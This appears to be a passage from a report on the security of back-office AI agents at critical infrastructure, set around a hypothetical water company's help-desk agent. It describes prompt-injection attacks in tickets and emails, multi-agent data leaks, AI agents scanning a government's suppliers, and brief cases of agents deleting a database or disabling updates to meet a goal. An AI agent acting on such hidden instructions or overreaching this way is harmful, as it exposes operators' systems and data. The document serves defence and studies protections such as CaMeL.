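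To have a backup supplier, the company must pay for a second contract and a second security review, and every extra connector gives attackers another way in. The company also has to keep the backup working, perhaps by sending it a tenth of all tickets. Otherwise it may discover during an outage that the backup's password has expired. The backup does not help if the failure is in a cloud that both suppliers use or in the company's own register of accounts. It may also be slow during an outage, because the failed supplier's other customers will be moving to it too.

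More countries are also seeking a domestic alternative, even when it is not the most capable, according to *How a surge in defence and dual-use technology investment* (2026), a paper from the think tank Chatham House. This protects them from a foreign supplier's decisions, but their staff may have to use a weaker model every day to guard against an event that might never happen.

The company can reduce lock-in by keeping its instructions, ticket history and tool descriptions in formats that any supplier can read, and by sending requests through a gateway that can switch between models. It then gives up features that only one supplier offers. The gateway also becomes a single point of failure, and the LiteLLM attack showed that such gateways are attractive targets. Two models can behave differently even through the same standard connection, so an instruction that reliably stops one from resetting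 administrators' passwords may not stop the other. Before switching, the company could run several hundred old tickets through the new model and compare its actions with the correct ones.

A rehearsed manual fallback covers the widest range of failures, because it can work even when every AI supplier is unavailable. It can be limited to urgent work. If 90 of the water company's 600 daily tickets are urgent, its four technicians can deal with those and leave the rest, provided they can tell which are urgent without the agent's help. They also need emergency accounts with the right permissions, and instructions they can open when the network is down. During the CrowdStrike failure, the keys some organisations needed to repair their computers were reportedly on servers that had also crashed.

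A one-day exercise every quarter would take 16 technician-days a year and delay about 400 tickets each time. The company would also have to stop cutting staff at some point, which may cost more than the exercises and would remove part of the saving that justified the agent. A fallback designed for a one-day outage will not last through a month-long one, and staff working by hand will repeat the agent's errors if they rely on a database it has corrupted.

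An exit plan prepares a company to stop using a product permanently. It lists every use of the product, including inside other suppliers' software, and sets out how to retrieve the data, who would replace the supplier and how long that would take. Hogan Lovells recommend settling early who may keep using and adapting an AI tool if the relationship breaks down, including whether other contractors or a successor supplier may do so. The customer has the most bargaining power before it signs, but urgent purchases often leave these questions open. The plan takes staff time to write and goes out of date whenever someone connects the product to another system. It would be of little use in a sudden outage, when the company needs people who can do the work by hand.

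## How an office failure reaches physical and military operations

A back-office failure can stop a pump or delay a convoy in four ways. Attackers may use office accounts or network links to get into operational technology (OT). They may also use office documents to plan an attack. An operation may stop because it needs an office system that is down. Finally, people may do the wrong physical work because a record is wrong.

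*Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), by the American agency CISA and partners from six other countries, sorts uses of AI by the Purdue model, a common map of an industrial company's networks. Levels 0 to 3 contain the sensors, controllers and control-room software, and levels 4 and 5 contain the business systems. Language models typically work on levels 4 and 5, sometimes with data exported from the operational technology network. The water company's help-desk agent is therefore several levels away from a pump, and the danger depends on how many of those levels its accounts let it cross.

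### Accounts and network links

An attacker who starts at the help desk can do harm through a pump's controller only if several conditions are met. The attacker must control an office account or an agent. That account or agent must have access to the OT network or the gateway in front of it, or be able to reset an account that does. The attacker must also know which command would do harm, and the equipment must have no safeguard that blocks it.

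Suppose the water company uses the same accounts on both networks. If an attacker gets the help-desk agent to reset a control engineer's password, the new password also opens the remote gateway to the control room. A code sent to the engineer's phone would normally stop the attacker, but not if the agent can also register a new phone, which is a common help-desk request.

The usual barrier is separation between the two networks. Many operators put a buffer zone between them and route outside connections through a single monitored computer. CISA and its partners prefer that the OT network push data out and that no outside system have standing access to it. For example, the pump sensors send their readings to a server in the buffer zone, where the office AI reads them. An attacker who took over the office AI would get the readings but no connection back to the pumps.

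Suppliers can weaken this barrier. The agencies note that some industrial devices now have built-in AI that may need an internet connection, and they advise operators to ask suppliers whether the connection can be avoided. Otherwise a new device could reopen a route that the company's engineers had closed.

Office and OT networks are sometimes less separate than they appear on a network diagram. In February 2024 the US government and its allies published an advisory on Volt Typhoon, a Chinese state hacking group that had broken into American infrastructure organisations. At one water organisation, the group got in with an administrator's credentials and over nine months worked its way to a server next to the OT equipment. The server held saved connection settings that may have given access to water treatment plants, wells and an electrical substation. The group did this with stolen credentials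 and without misleading an AI agent, but an agent running on that server might have found the same settings, much as the PocketOS agent found a stray access token.

The equipment often has its own protection too. A mechanical relief valve opens at a certain pressure whatever the control software commands, and independent safety controllers shut a plant down when readings leave the safe range. In 2017 intruders reached the safety controllers of a petrochemical plant in Saudi Arabia with malware later named Triton. The controllers detected a fault and shut the plant down, as designed. However, staff had left a key switch on the controllers in the position that allows remote reprogramming, when they could simply have turned it.

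Several barriers give good protection only if they fail separately. Suppose an attacker has a one-in-ten chance of getting past each of three barriers: the office login, the gateway and the engineers' workstation. The chance of getting past all three is one in 1,000 if the barriers fail independently, but one in ten if the same administrator account opens them all. An AI agent that can reset administrators' passwords makes this kind of shared failure, known as a common-mode failure, more likely.

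### Documents that help an attacker

An attacker can also benefit from an office system that has no connection to the pumps. For that to happen, the system must hold detailed and reasonably current information about the equipment, the attacker must extract that information, and someone must later find a way to use it.

CISA and its partners tell operators to prioritise protecting engineering configuration data, which includes network diagrams, lists of equipment, operating sequences and safety information. They write that such data has "enduring value". A stolen diagram stays useful to an attacker for as long as the plant keeps the same layout, whereas a stolen password stops working once the company changes it.

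Suppose an attacker copies the water company's register of 1,000 pumps, which lists the model and software version of each controller. Six months later, a researcher announces a flaw in one controller model. The attacker searches the register and finds the 40 sites that use that model. The repair list shows which standby pumps are out of service this week. By combining the two documents, the attacker can identify a site with a vulnerable controller and no working standby pump until Friday.

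A human intruder could work this out from the files, but it would take time and some knowledge of pumps. An AI assistant connected to both documents might answer the question in one sentence. The agencies also warn that when operational data is collected in one place to train a model, a thief can use it to plan more targeted damage. They add that measurements such as pressures and flow rates, which would normally matter only briefly, may stay in a model trained on them.

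Staff can also give the information away. The critical-infrastructure survey *SoK* uses the term "shadow AI" for AI tools that people use at work without approval or a record. Its examples include using public chatbots for troubleshooting and incident analysis. An engineer trying to fix a fault at night may paste in a network diagram to get better answers.

The barriers here are limits on what each assistant can search, rules about what staff may send to outside services, and network separation, which an attacker would still have to get past even with perfect diagrams. It is hard to tell how well the limits work, because copying a diagram disrupts nothing, and if an attack follows two years later, investigators may never learn where the attacker got the diagram. Volt Typhoon did take diagrams and documents about OT equipment, so at least one capable group considers them worth stealing.

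### Operations that stop with the office

An attack on office systems can stop physical work without reaching any industrial equipment. This can happen when the work needs an office system that is unavailable, or when managers cannot rule out that the attack will spread. In either case, the work stops only if staff also lack a manual method that can handle the volume.

The standard example is Colonial Pipeline, whose network runs about 5,500 miles from Texas to New Jersey and carries roughly 45% of the fuel used on the US East Coast. In spring 2021 a criminal group called DarkSide got into the company's office systems through an old remote-access account that needed only a password. On 7 May an employee found a ransom demand, and the company shut down the whole pipeline that morning. It began restarting the pipeline on 12 May. By then thousands of filling stations had run out of fuel, partly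 because of panic buying.

Colonial's chief executive, Joseph Blount, told the US Senate that the company had stopped the pipeline to contain the attack and keep the malware away from the control systems. American agencies said they had no indication that the malware had directly affected the OT networks. CNN cited people briefed on the matter who gave another reason for the shutdown. They said the attack had damaged the billing system and the company feared it would not know how much to charge for the fuel it delivered.

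Both accounts may be true, but they point to different remedies. If Colonial mainly feared that the malware would spread, better separation, and better evidence that the separation worked, might have let the company keep pumping. Separation would not have helped with billing, for which the company needed another way to record how much fuel each customer had received.

Manual operation could have shortened the stoppage. Colonial ran one of its lines by hand for a limited time. In 2022 the US pipeline safety regulator proposed a penalty of nearly $1 million. It argued that the company had not planned adequately for a manual shutdown and restart, and that this had contributed to the national disruption.

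On the night of 19 September 2025, ransomware struck Collins Aerospace, whose MUSE software lets several airlines share check-in desks and boarding gates. Heathrow, Brussels and Berlin were among the airports affected. Aircraft and air traffic control still worked, but airline staff had to check passengers in by hand. This was too slow to handle a normal day's passengers, and Brussels asked airlines to cancel about half of the departures planned for 22 September.

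Jaguar Land Rover, the British carmaker, shut down its own IT systems after a cyberattack at the end of August 2025. It stopped production for about five weeks and began a gradual restart on 8 October. The Cyber Monitoring Centre, a British non-profit that rates the severity of such events, estimated that the attack cost the UK economy £1.9 billion and affected more than 5,000 organisations. Many of these were suppliers and dealers whose own computers were working normally.

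None of these three cases was an AI failure. They are evidence that failures in office systems can stop physical operations, and they suggest that the third premise of the critics' argument is sound, at least for this route. They don't show whether AI makes such stoppages more likely. A back-office AI agent could give an attacker initial access, as the old account did at Colonial, or its own outage could stop operations.

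Of the agent incidents described earlier, the deletion of the PocketOS database is perhaps the closest to this kind of failure, because a coding agent's mistake at one supplier interrupted a service that car rental firms used for their daily work. Car rental is not critical infrastructure, but if an agent at a company like Collins had deleted the check-in database, passengers at Brussels would have queued much as they did.

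CISA and its partners advise that any process using AI should be able to revert to ordinary automation or manual control, and that incident response plans should include ways to bypass or replace the AI. This advice covers only AI in operational technology (OT), so a water company could follow all of it in the control room and still be unable to send out repair crews if it had not planned for losing the help desk or the repair list.

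### Wrong records and the work they direct

When a database wrongly lists a worn pump as healthy, the error does physical harm only if several other things go wrong. A person or program has to act on the record without checking the pump. The pump has to fail before the next inspection, and any standby pump has to be unavailable. Most wrong records do no physical harm because at least one of these conditions is not met.

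The barriers are therefore mostly ordinary engineering practices, such as inspections, local alarms, spare equipment and automatic shutdown. The agencies suggest training staff to check what an AI system reports against other evidence, such as vibration or temperature readings and their own senses. A technician standing next to a failing bearing can often hear it, provided the repair list includes a visit to that machine.

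The guidance says language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in OT environments. If an AI office assistant sorts repair jobs into urgent and routine, and crews visit only the urgent ones, its labels have much the same effect as safety decisions, even though it does not formally make them.

The agencies' own example of predictive maintenance has a similar gap. In it, a fictional company wants AI to detect generator failures 30 days in advance, cut downtime by 25% and cut maintenance costs by 15%. The only risk the agencies mention is replacing equipment too early. That would waste money, but missing a failing generator could cause an outage, and a system designed to cut maintenance costs might be more likely to miss one.

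False alarms matter as well, and the guidance advises operators to compare them with the number of real faults. Suppose ten of the water company's 1,000 pumps are about to fail. A model detects 90% of failing pumps and wrongly flags 5% of healthy ones. It produces:

0.9 × 10 = 9 correct alerts

0.05 × 990 ≈ 50 false alerts

Nine of the ten failing pumps trigger an alert, but only about 15% of all alerts are correct. Crews who find nothing wrong on most visits may start to delay inspections, which would make the nine correct alerts much less useful.

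A wrong record in one company can also affect another. *SoK* defines cross-system cascade risk as the possibility that a local failure or bad decision involving AI spreads to other infrastructure. Engineers have long mapped physical dependencies, such as a hospital's need for electricity. Two water companies with no shared pipes would look independent on such a map, even if both used the same maintenance assistant and it misread the same type of inspection form at both.

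The guidance distinguishes AI that only makes recommendations from AI that directly influences control, where a problem can grow before operators notice it. Back-office AI nearly always just makes recommendations, so there is usually time to catch its errors. There is less time when another program acts on the recommendation automatically, as the scheduling program does when it books repair crews from the database.

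### Suppliers as targets in Taiwan

Attackers who want to reach infrastructure may start with the companies that supply it. A July 2026 campaign against Taiwan's government provides some evidence of this, although the attackers used AI as a tool rather than exploiting it as a weakness.

The Israeli security company Dream described the campaign on 12 August without naming the government. The Financial Times identified the targets as Taiwanese, and Taiwan's Ministry of Digital Affairs confirmed AI-assisted attacks the next day. According to The Straits Times' *Taiwan says it was targeted in AI-driven hacking campaign in July*, the ministry said the attacks came from overseas, the affected bodies had dealt with them, and its cyber security institute had issued warnings from 20 July.

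Most of the detail comes from Dream, which found an online archive of 1,395 files left by the operation. HotNews.ro's *Agenți AI au atacat agenția de siguranță nucleară a Taiwanului*, relaying The Register, describes up to eight AI agents working in 12 waves between 1 and 4 July. From one government portal, they identified 21 connected systems, one of which exposed its full user list to anyone. They then guessed passwords based on employees' ID numbers and broke into 85 accounts. 84 of those accounts also gave access to a department's internal system, including pages for managing equipment. The agents copied more than 2,500 personnel records.

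They then scanned other targets, which SecureWorld's *Inside the First Confirmed Fully Autonomous AI Cyberattack on a Government* lists as the government's IT suppliers, the nuclear safety agency, a government email system and several energy companies. Other reports put the number of energy companies at seven or more. Rob Smith, who runs an advisory firm, argues in an opinion column for SC Media that targeting suppliers was "part of the design". He also mentions that supply-chain targeting was one of the agents' assigned functions, which supports his argument.

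However, a scan only searches for weaknesses, and the reports do not describe a break-in at the nuclear safety agency or an interruption at an energy company. Scans are also very common. Taiwan's National Security Bureau counted an average of 2.63 million Chinese cyberattacks a day on the island's key infrastructure in 2025, a figure so high that it presumably includes many automated probes.

The sources also disagree about how much the AI did alone. SecureWorld's headline calls the attack fully autonomous, while the ministry described a mixture of manual work and AI agents. Cris Thomas, a researcher at the code security company Semgrep, told Reuters that somebody still had to choose the target. For infrastructure operators, this matters less than which suppliers attackers choose. If an AI agent can search a supplier for weaknesses in a few minutes, a small IT firm that once seemed too unimportant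 to attack may now get the same attention as its customers.

### Readiness and other military effects

Armed forces depend on contractors and office systems for transport, spare parts, repairs and staffing. Many of the records of this work are unclassified because no single record would help an enemy. The risk comes from aggregation, which means combining these records until they reveal something sensitive.

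Suppose a transport unit has 60 trucks. The parts system shows that 15 need new gearboxes, which will arrive in six weeks. The personnel system lists 80 qualified drivers, 50 of whom are on leave or attending courses. That leaves 45 working trucks but only 30 drivers, so the unit can move half its fleet. A fuel contract shows a large delivery to a port on 10 June. Someone who can read all three records has a fair estimate of what the unit can do, when it may leave and from where.

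Under a 2009 US executive order, officials may classify a compilation of unclassified items if together they reveal something that deserves protection and that the separate items do not. But someone has to notice that the compilation exists. When the items are in separate databases, an analyst usually has to compile them deliberately, and a security officer can review the result. An AI assistant connected to all the databases compiles an answer whenever somebody asks, and that answer may never reach anyone whose job is to classify it.

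Attackers were interested in this kind of data before the current AI tools existed. In 2014 a US Senate committee reported at least 20 successful intrusions in one year, which it attributed to China, into companies working for US Transportation Command. The command, which moves American troops and equipment around the world, knew about only two of them. If a contractor had an AI assistant that could search every shipment, attackers could exploit a similar theft more quickly.

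An armed force can limit an assistant to the records a user needs, watch for unusually broad questions and review which databases an agent can combine. An old copy of the data is also much less useful to an enemy than continuous access, because an estimate of how many trucks can move may be wrong within a fortnight. But restricting access slows planners, who have good reasons to combine the same records. A logistics officer who has to ask three offices how many trucks are available will probably wait longer for the answer than an enemy with access to all three offices' systems.

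Office data may also give an enemy an incomplete picture, since a unit short of drivers can borrow some. Satellites and local observers can already reveal some troop movements, so aggregated office data adds most when it shows something hard to see from outside, such as a shortage of one spare part across a whole fleet.

Halted systems and wrong records can affect military operations even without an enemy attack. The Defense Logistics Agency's virtual agent can already cancel an order. If a similar agent wrongly cancelled the order for the 15 gearboxes and nobody noticed until the delivery date, the trucks would be off the road for at least another six weeks, assuming a new order took as long as the first. A unit with spare gearboxes in its own store would be barely affected, but one that had cut its stock because the ordering system was so reliable would have to leave a quarter of its trucks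 behind.

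## Technical controls on what an agent can do

An organisation can prevent many of the failures described so far with ordinary security engineering, but no single control prevents them all. Suppose the water company installed its ticket agent in a hurry. The agent shares an administrator account with a backup script, so it can delete any user and edit the maintenance database. The account's key has not changed for two years. One language model both reads the tickets and chooses which tools to use. The agent can make changes without approval and delete its own logs, and its server can reach the gateway to the control room.

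### Tickets that need no agent

Before securing the agent, the company could consider removing low-value work instead of automating it, as the Australian Signals Directorate and its partner agencies advise. Suppose 200 of the agent's 480 daily tickets come from people whose accounts locked after three wrong passwords. If the identity system unlocked accounts automatically after 15 minutes, those tickets would disappear, and the agent would no longer need permission to unlock accounts.

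The new setting would give someone guessing passwords three tries every 15 minutes, or 288 a day. That is tolerable if logins also require a code from a phone. The other 280 tickets still need a person or an agent.

### Identity and short-lived keys

The company now gives the agent an account that no other program uses. The agencies recommend that every agent have its own cryptographic identity, a secret key or certificate that proves which agent is making a request. They also recommend a register of approved agents, which staff regularly check against the agents actually running. Other systems should refuse any agent or key missing from the register.

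The company also cancels the two-year-old key. When the agent starts a ticket, a separate service issues a key that works for ten minutes. The thieves in the Drift case took tokens no later than June 2025 and could still use them in August, long after a ten-minute key would have expired. Staff can now see which program made a change, and they can switch off the agent without stopping the backups.

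Short-lived keys are little help if an attacker controls the agent's server, because the attacker can keep requesting new ones. They also don't protect against an instruction hidden in a ticket, because the agent would carry it out under its own name with a valid key.

### The fewest permissions

The agent now only answers questions and resets forgotten passwords, so it can still read tickets and help articles, reply, look up accounts and reset passwords. It can no longer delete accounts, register phones, change access lists or edit the maintenance database. Of the company's 2,000 accounts, 60 belong to administrators and control engineers, and the agent can no longer reset the passwords for those 60.

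The agencies add that an agent should not be able to change its own permissions. If it passes a task to another agent, the permission should expire, and a record should show who granted it. These rules make it harder for an agent's access to grow unnoticed.

If the agent misreads a ticket, it can no longer delete an account or mark a worn pump as serviced. It can still wrongly reset the password on any of the other 1,940 accounts, and a stranger may be able to trick it into doing so.

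### A check at every action

At this point the identity system checks only whether the agent may reset passwords in general. The company therefore puts a small program between the agent and its tools to check each request. Before a reset, this program confirms four things:

- The ticket is open.
- The person who filed it has proved who they are, for example with a code sent to their registered phone.
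- The account belongs to that person.
- The agent has made fewer than 20 resets in the past hour.

The checking program is ordinary code with fixed rules, so an attacker cannot get around it by rewording a ticket. The agencies recommend checking every request centrally in this way and making the agent prove its identity again before each privileged request, so that it cannot keep acting on an outdated approval.

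A malicious ticket can now lead to a reset on only one account instead of 1,940. The same approach would have stopped Costello's ServiceNow attack if the check had used the rights of the person who filed the ticket instead of the administrator's.

However, an honest employee can file a ticket that contains an outsider's text. For example, an engineer might paste in a supplier's email that contains a hidden instruction to send the site's network diagram to an outside address. The engineer is entitled to see the diagram, so a check on the engineer's rights would let the agent fetch it.

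### Separating the reader from the actor

Filters and detectors catch many known prompt injections, but researchers have found that determined attackers who adapt to them can usually get some through. An alternative is to design the system so that hidden text cannot control which action the agent takes, even if it misleads a model.

The software developer Simon Willison proposed the Dual LLM pattern in 2023. It uses a privileged language model, which can call tools but never reads untrusted text, and a quarantined one, which reads that text but has no tools. If the quarantined model summarises an email, the privileged model receives only a label for the summary. It can use the label to tell the program to display the summary, without reading the summary itself.

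*Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Willison, 2025) describes a paper by 11 researchers from organisations including IBM, Google and Microsoft that collects several designs of this kind. All of them are built to prevent agents from solving arbitrary tasks. That restriction is probably less of a problem for a help desk than for a general assistant, because most help desk tickets fall into a few types.

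### How CaMeL works

The 2025 Google DeepMind paper *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* introduced CaMeL ("capabilities for machine learning"), the best-known development of the Dual LLM pattern. CaMeL separates control flow (the choice and order of actions) from data flow (the movement of information between them).

Suppose an IT supervisor types, "Send the person who filed ticket 4127 the guide for the device they mention." CaMeL would handle the request as follows:

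1. The privileged model reads the supervisor's request but not the ticket. It writes a short program in a restricted form of the Python language. The program fetches the ticket, extracts the device name and reply address, finds the guide and emails it.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program line by line.
3. To extract the device name and address, the interpreter gives the ticket to the quarantined model. This model can return only the kind of value the program asked for, such as an email address.
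4. The interpreter tags every value with its source and the people who may read it. These tags are the "capabilities" in CaMeL's name. Anything derived from the ticket keeps a tag marking it as untrusted.
5. Before each tool call, the interpreter compares the tags with the company's policies. A policy might require a person's approval before the agent sends a document to an address that came from a ticket.

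If the ticket also contains the sentence "reset the administrator's password", the system does not act on it, because the program has no such step and the quarantined model cannot add one. An attacker might still get the quarantined model to return the wrong address or to name the network diagram as the device. The Dual LLM pattern alone would not catch this, but CaMeL can in step 5 if the company has written a suitable policy.

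In *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, Willison (2025) calls CaMeL the first mitigation he has seen that claims strong guarantees. He also points out that the quarantined model can be smaller because its job is easier, so a company could run it on its own computers. The supplier of the privileged model would then never see what the tickets say.

### What CaMeL does not cover

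CaMeL treats the user's request as trusted. In the agencies' patch-agent scenario, an insider openly asks the agent to delete the firewall logs, and CaMeL would allow this unless a policy forbade it. CaMeL also does not make the quarantined model accurate, so if a ticket gives a false pressure reading, the agent may repeat it in its summary.

Help desks face a more serious difficulty because the ticket is both untrusted data and the request itself. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) notes that the Dual LLM pattern cannot handle tasks whose steps are set out in untrusted data. A ticket saying "please set up my new laptop as described below" sets such a task.

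The water company can get around this by having its staff write a fixed plan for each common type of ticket. The quarantined model reads the ticket and picks a type from a list, and the interpreter runs the matching plan. Tickets that fit no type go to a technician.

An attacker can still influence which plan runs. CaMeL prevents untrusted text from adding a branch to a program, but the text may still determine which existing branch the program takes. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026) analyses these designs mathematically and finds that tags that track only data do not protect every plan with branches. CaMeL has a strict mode intended to close this gap. If the company has twelve plans, it should assume that a malicious ticket can trigger any of them, so it still needs the per-action checks and should make sure that no plan does much harm.

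*The LLMbda Calculus* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026) reports smaller gaps in how CaMeL tracks secrets. In the paper's example, CaMeL marks a value as secret only if a step that depends on the secret changes it. A program can therefore reveal something about the secret by leaving a value unchanged. An attacker who cannot influence the program would probably struggle to exploit this.

### How many tasks CaMeL completes

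AgentDojo is a benchmark of 97 ordinary tasks in banking, travel, messaging and office work, along with attacks hidden in the data. In tests by CaMeL's developers, an agent using that defence completed 77% of the tasks, compared with 84% for an undefended agent. Later tests by other researchers gave lower figures.

*SecureClaw* (2026), which presents a rival defence to CaMeL, reports that none of 629 attacks succeeded against CaMeL, but CaMeL completed only 29 of the 97 tasks when there was no attack. SecureClaw completed 59, although a few attacks succeeded against it. In *CaMeLoT*, Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026) ran the tasks with a small Claude model and no attacks. They report that CaMeL completed 49 and wrongly blocked many of the others. Garby and colleagues found that switching on CaMeL's policy checks halved the number of banking tasks it completed.

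These results are hard to combine because the researchers used different models, policies and adaptations of the software. *SecureClaw* also compares CaMeL with its own system. The results still suggest that 77% was close to the best case.

Some of the loss occurs because CaMeL's privileged model has to write its program without seeing what the tools return, whereas an ordinary agent can look at a tool's output before deciding what to do next. With CaMeL, the company must therefore describe in advance what each tool returns. This seems to be less of a problem for better models. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) tested CaMeL without policies on 112 professional tasks from another benchmark, AssetOpsBench. CaMeL reduced the success rate by 21.6 percentage points on average across five models, and by 13.4 points for the two strongest.

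If the water company's agent could not finish 13.4% of its 280 daily tickets, about 38 more would go to the technicians, raising their total from 120 to 158. At 21.6%, the total would be about 180, still below the 200 that four people can close. The help desk could therefore probably cope with CaMeL, provided that it had not cut its staff any further and that the agent passed on the tickets it could not finish.

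### Designs that build on CaMeL

Peters-Gill and colleagues also showed that several agents can be unsafe together even if CaMeL protects each one. In their test, a coordinating agent asked a database agent for details of job applicants, summarised them and told a notification agent to send the summary to a colleague. The database contained a planted instruction, which the first two agents treated as data. But the notification agent trusted the coordinator's request, which included the summary, and emailed the applicants' details to an outsider.

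Their remedy, multi-CaMeL, gives each agent separate channels for instructions and data, and the interpreter stops untrusted data from entering the instruction channel. They tested five models with 949 attack cases each. On average, 12.9% of attacks succeeded with no protection, 0.2% with CaMeL on each agent and none with multi-CaMeL. However, no attack succeeded against GPT-5.5 even without protection, so the benchmark's attacks may be too weak to show how multi-CaMeL would perform against a skilled attacker. One of the researchers, Ilia Shumailov, also worked on CaMeL.

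CaMeLoT, whose developers include researchers at Norway's defence research establishment, checks a whole plan before any tool runs. This suits rules about the order of events, such as:

Always (the agent isolates a computer → the response team has approved it)

CaMeLoT turns the plan into a map of every path the program could take. A program called a model checker then searches the map for a path that breaks a rule. If it finds one, the privileged model receives a description of the path and tries to repair the plan. In one test, a user said time was short and asked the agent to skip the approval and isolate a workstation. CaMeLoT rejected the plan, but a simplified version of CaMeL did not. This shows what CaMeLoT adds, but it does not show that CaMeL works badly, because Nikolaou and colleagues chose rules that CaMeL was not designed to express.

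CaMeLoT cannot check facts known only when the plan runs, such as who can currently open a shared file. It could reproduce 22 of CaMeL's 28 security policies for AgentDojo, and CaMeL handles the rest.

Garby and colleagues built an agent on software whose security properties they proved mathematically, using a computer to check the proofs. The agent resisted all but two of 1,296 attacks on the banking tasks. Both successful attacks used a command that lets a plan mark untrusted data as trusted. Practical systems need some exception of this kind, so reviewers should look closely at where a plan uses it.

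There seems to be no published evidence on how CaMeL or these later designs perform in a working organisation. Benchmarks also leave a lot out. *Connecting the Dots in Agentic AI Security* (Baek, Abuadbba and colleagues, 2026) closely examined 22 studies of attacks on agents. The studies mostly tested single agents, and few tested defences against attackers who adapted to them.

For the water company, separation prevents the hidden instruction from adding an action, and a policy on outgoing documents would stop the network diagram from leaving. The agent can still misunderstand a ticket or run the wrong plan, and its server is still connected to the control-room gateway.

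### Isolation

The company moves the agent's server to a separate part of the network, where it can reach the ticketing platform, the checking program and the model, but not the control-room gateway. The server holds no saved logins, spare keys or files shared with other programs, all of which gave agents unexpected access in earlier cases. Control engineers get separate accounts for the operational technology (OT) network, so their office passwords do not work there.

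An attacker who takes over the agent now has no direct route to a pump controller. Some tools can be isolated further. GE Vernova designed the assistant it installed at two gas power plants to run without an outside connection, which suggests that full isolation is practical for software that only searches and explains documents.

A ticket agent has to send replies, so the company cannot isolate it completely, and those replies can leak data. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (Qi, Li and colleagues, 2026) cites EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot that Microsoft has since fixed. A specially written email could make the assistant expose sensitive data without the user clicking on anything. Isolation also does not protect repair crews from a wrong maintenance record, or the company from a malicious update to the checking program, so the company still needs the data and supplier controls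 described earlier.

### Approval for changes that are hard to undo

Some tickets need changes that the agent can no longer make, such as adding a technician to the maintenance system's access list. The agent can prepare the change and send it to a staff member. If that person approves, a separate program makes the change with a key that works only once.

The agencies recommend human approval for actions where a mistake could do serious harm, including resetting systems, deleting critical records and sending data out of the network. They also say that system designers or operators, not the agent, should decide which actions need approval. Otherwise an agent that misjudges a change could also be wrong about whether it needs approval.

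People become less careful when they have to approve too much. Suppose the company requires approval for 300 actions a day, and one request in 3,000 is harmful. Reviewing each for one minute would take five hours a day, and the approver would see a harmful request about once every ten days. After hundreds of harmless requests, most people would start approving them without checking. Willison warns that constant requests can lead people to say yes to everything, and notes that even the security researcher Troy Hunt fell for a phishing email when he was jet-lagged.

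There seems to be no good public measurement of how often people catch harmful requests from office agents. Hospitals offer a rough comparison. *Overriding of Drug Safety Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (van der Sijs et al., 2006) found that clinicians overrode 49% to 96% of alerts. Many of the alerts were irrelevant, so overriding them was often reasonable, but people who see irrelevant alerts also learn to expect that the next one will not matter.

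The water company should therefore require approval for few changes. If only 12 changes a day need it, a technician can spend five minutes on each and finish within an hour. The approval screen should show the exact change, taken from the command itself, because an AI-written summary may leave out the important part, as it did in NVIDIA's test.

The agencies also suggest having other agents approve moderate-risk actions, and requiring approval from both those agents and a human for high-risk ones. This reduces the work for people, but it may protect less than it appears to, because models often share weaknesses.

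Approval prevents some serious mistakes, but not those the approver misses or those made in the many smaller actions that nobody reviews.

### Rollback and logs

The company next ensures that as many changes as possible can be undone. The checking program saves the old value before it passes on a change. Deletions by any agent take effect after 48 hours, as they now do at Railway following the PocketOS incident. The agencies also recommend keeping earlier versions of the agent itself, so that staff can return to one that worked if an update makes the agent behave strangely.

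The checking program also writes the logs to a server that the agent cannot change. Each entry records the ticket, the plan, the requested action, the result of the check and any human approval. An investigator can then see which agent changed an account and why. If someone asks an agent to "clean up" the logs, the agencies advise holding the request until a person has reviewed it.

Qi and colleagues recommend tamper-evident logs at every stage of an agent's work, not only when it uses a tool. The agencies agree that broad logging is needed but warn that agents' logs are very large and often repetitive. They also note that tools may act outside the part of the system an organisation monitors.

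With rollback, the company may lose a few hours to a wrong change instead of losing its data, and an attacker can no longer use the agent to erase the evidence. But the company cannot recall a document that has left the network or undo what someone did with a stolen password. It also has to notice an error before reversing it.

### Controls written for agents

Much of this redesign would suit any important piece of software. The agencies list least privilege, short-lived keys and strong authentication among the measures an organisation should have in place before it uses agents at all. Some of their other advice goes beyond ordinary IT practice:

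- Give reading, coordinating and acting to different agents, with strict limits on what passes between them.
- Compare an agent's current goal with the approved one before it acts.
- Reduce an agent's permissions automatically if it behaves unexpectedly.
- Write tool descriptions in a standard, neutral style, because agents choose tools with persuasive descriptions more often.

Automatically reducing the agent's permissions is probably the easiest control to add here. If the checking program refuses five of the agent's requests within an hour, it could suspend the agent's right to reset passwords until a technician has looked at the tickets. An attacker could file bad tickets to trigger the suspension, but technicians could handle resets in the meantime. Comparing goals is harder because a goal such as "keep the servers running" can justify a bad action. The agencies give the example of an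 agent that disables security updates to avoid restarting the machines.

### Wider autonomy in stages

The agencies recommend widening an agent's autonomy in small steps, using continuous evaluation to decide when to extend or reduce its access. The water company might start with an agent that only drafts replies, then let it send routine answers, and later let it reset passwords for ordinary staff.

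A successful trial is weaker evidence than it may seem. If an agent handles n tickets without a harmful error, the company can be about 95% confident that its true error rate is below:

3 / n

After 3,000 tickets, or about 11 days at 280 a day, the company could say only that the rate of harmful errors is probably below one in 1,000. That would still allow one about every four days. Showing that the rate is below one in 100,000 would take 300,000 tickets, or nearly three years. A new model or tool could also change the rate and make the earlier results out of date.

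The company therefore cannot wait for proof that the agent almost never makes mistakes. It would do better to extend the agent's autonomy first to actions already shown to be reversible, such as changing a ticket's category. An attacker might also leave the agent alone during the trial and wait until it has more permissions, so even a perfect trial would not be a good reason to let the agent reset a control engineer's password.

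## Assurance and how a deployment is shown to be safe enough

Assurance is the full set of evidence and argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use in a stated place. A trial that finds no problems with the water company's ticket agent is one piece of that evidence.

Assurance is broader than a security control, a compliance check or a benchmark score. A program that refuses to reset a control engineer's password is a security control. An auditor who confirms that the company has this program, and a written policy requiring it, has checked compliance. A test in which the agent's language model resists 98% of hidden instructions gives a benchmark score. The company could have all three and still not know whether a malicious ticket could give an attacker access to the control room's systems. To find out, someone has to explain how the program, the accounts and the network work together,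 test that explanation on the company's own systems, and write down what would make it wrong.

### What safety engineers ask for

Engineers who build railway signals or emergency shutdown systems usually begin with a hazard analysis. They list the ways the system could cause harm, estimate how severe and how likely each one is, and record what prevents it. The analysis covers a stated use, so approving a valve controller for cold water does not show that it is safe for steam.

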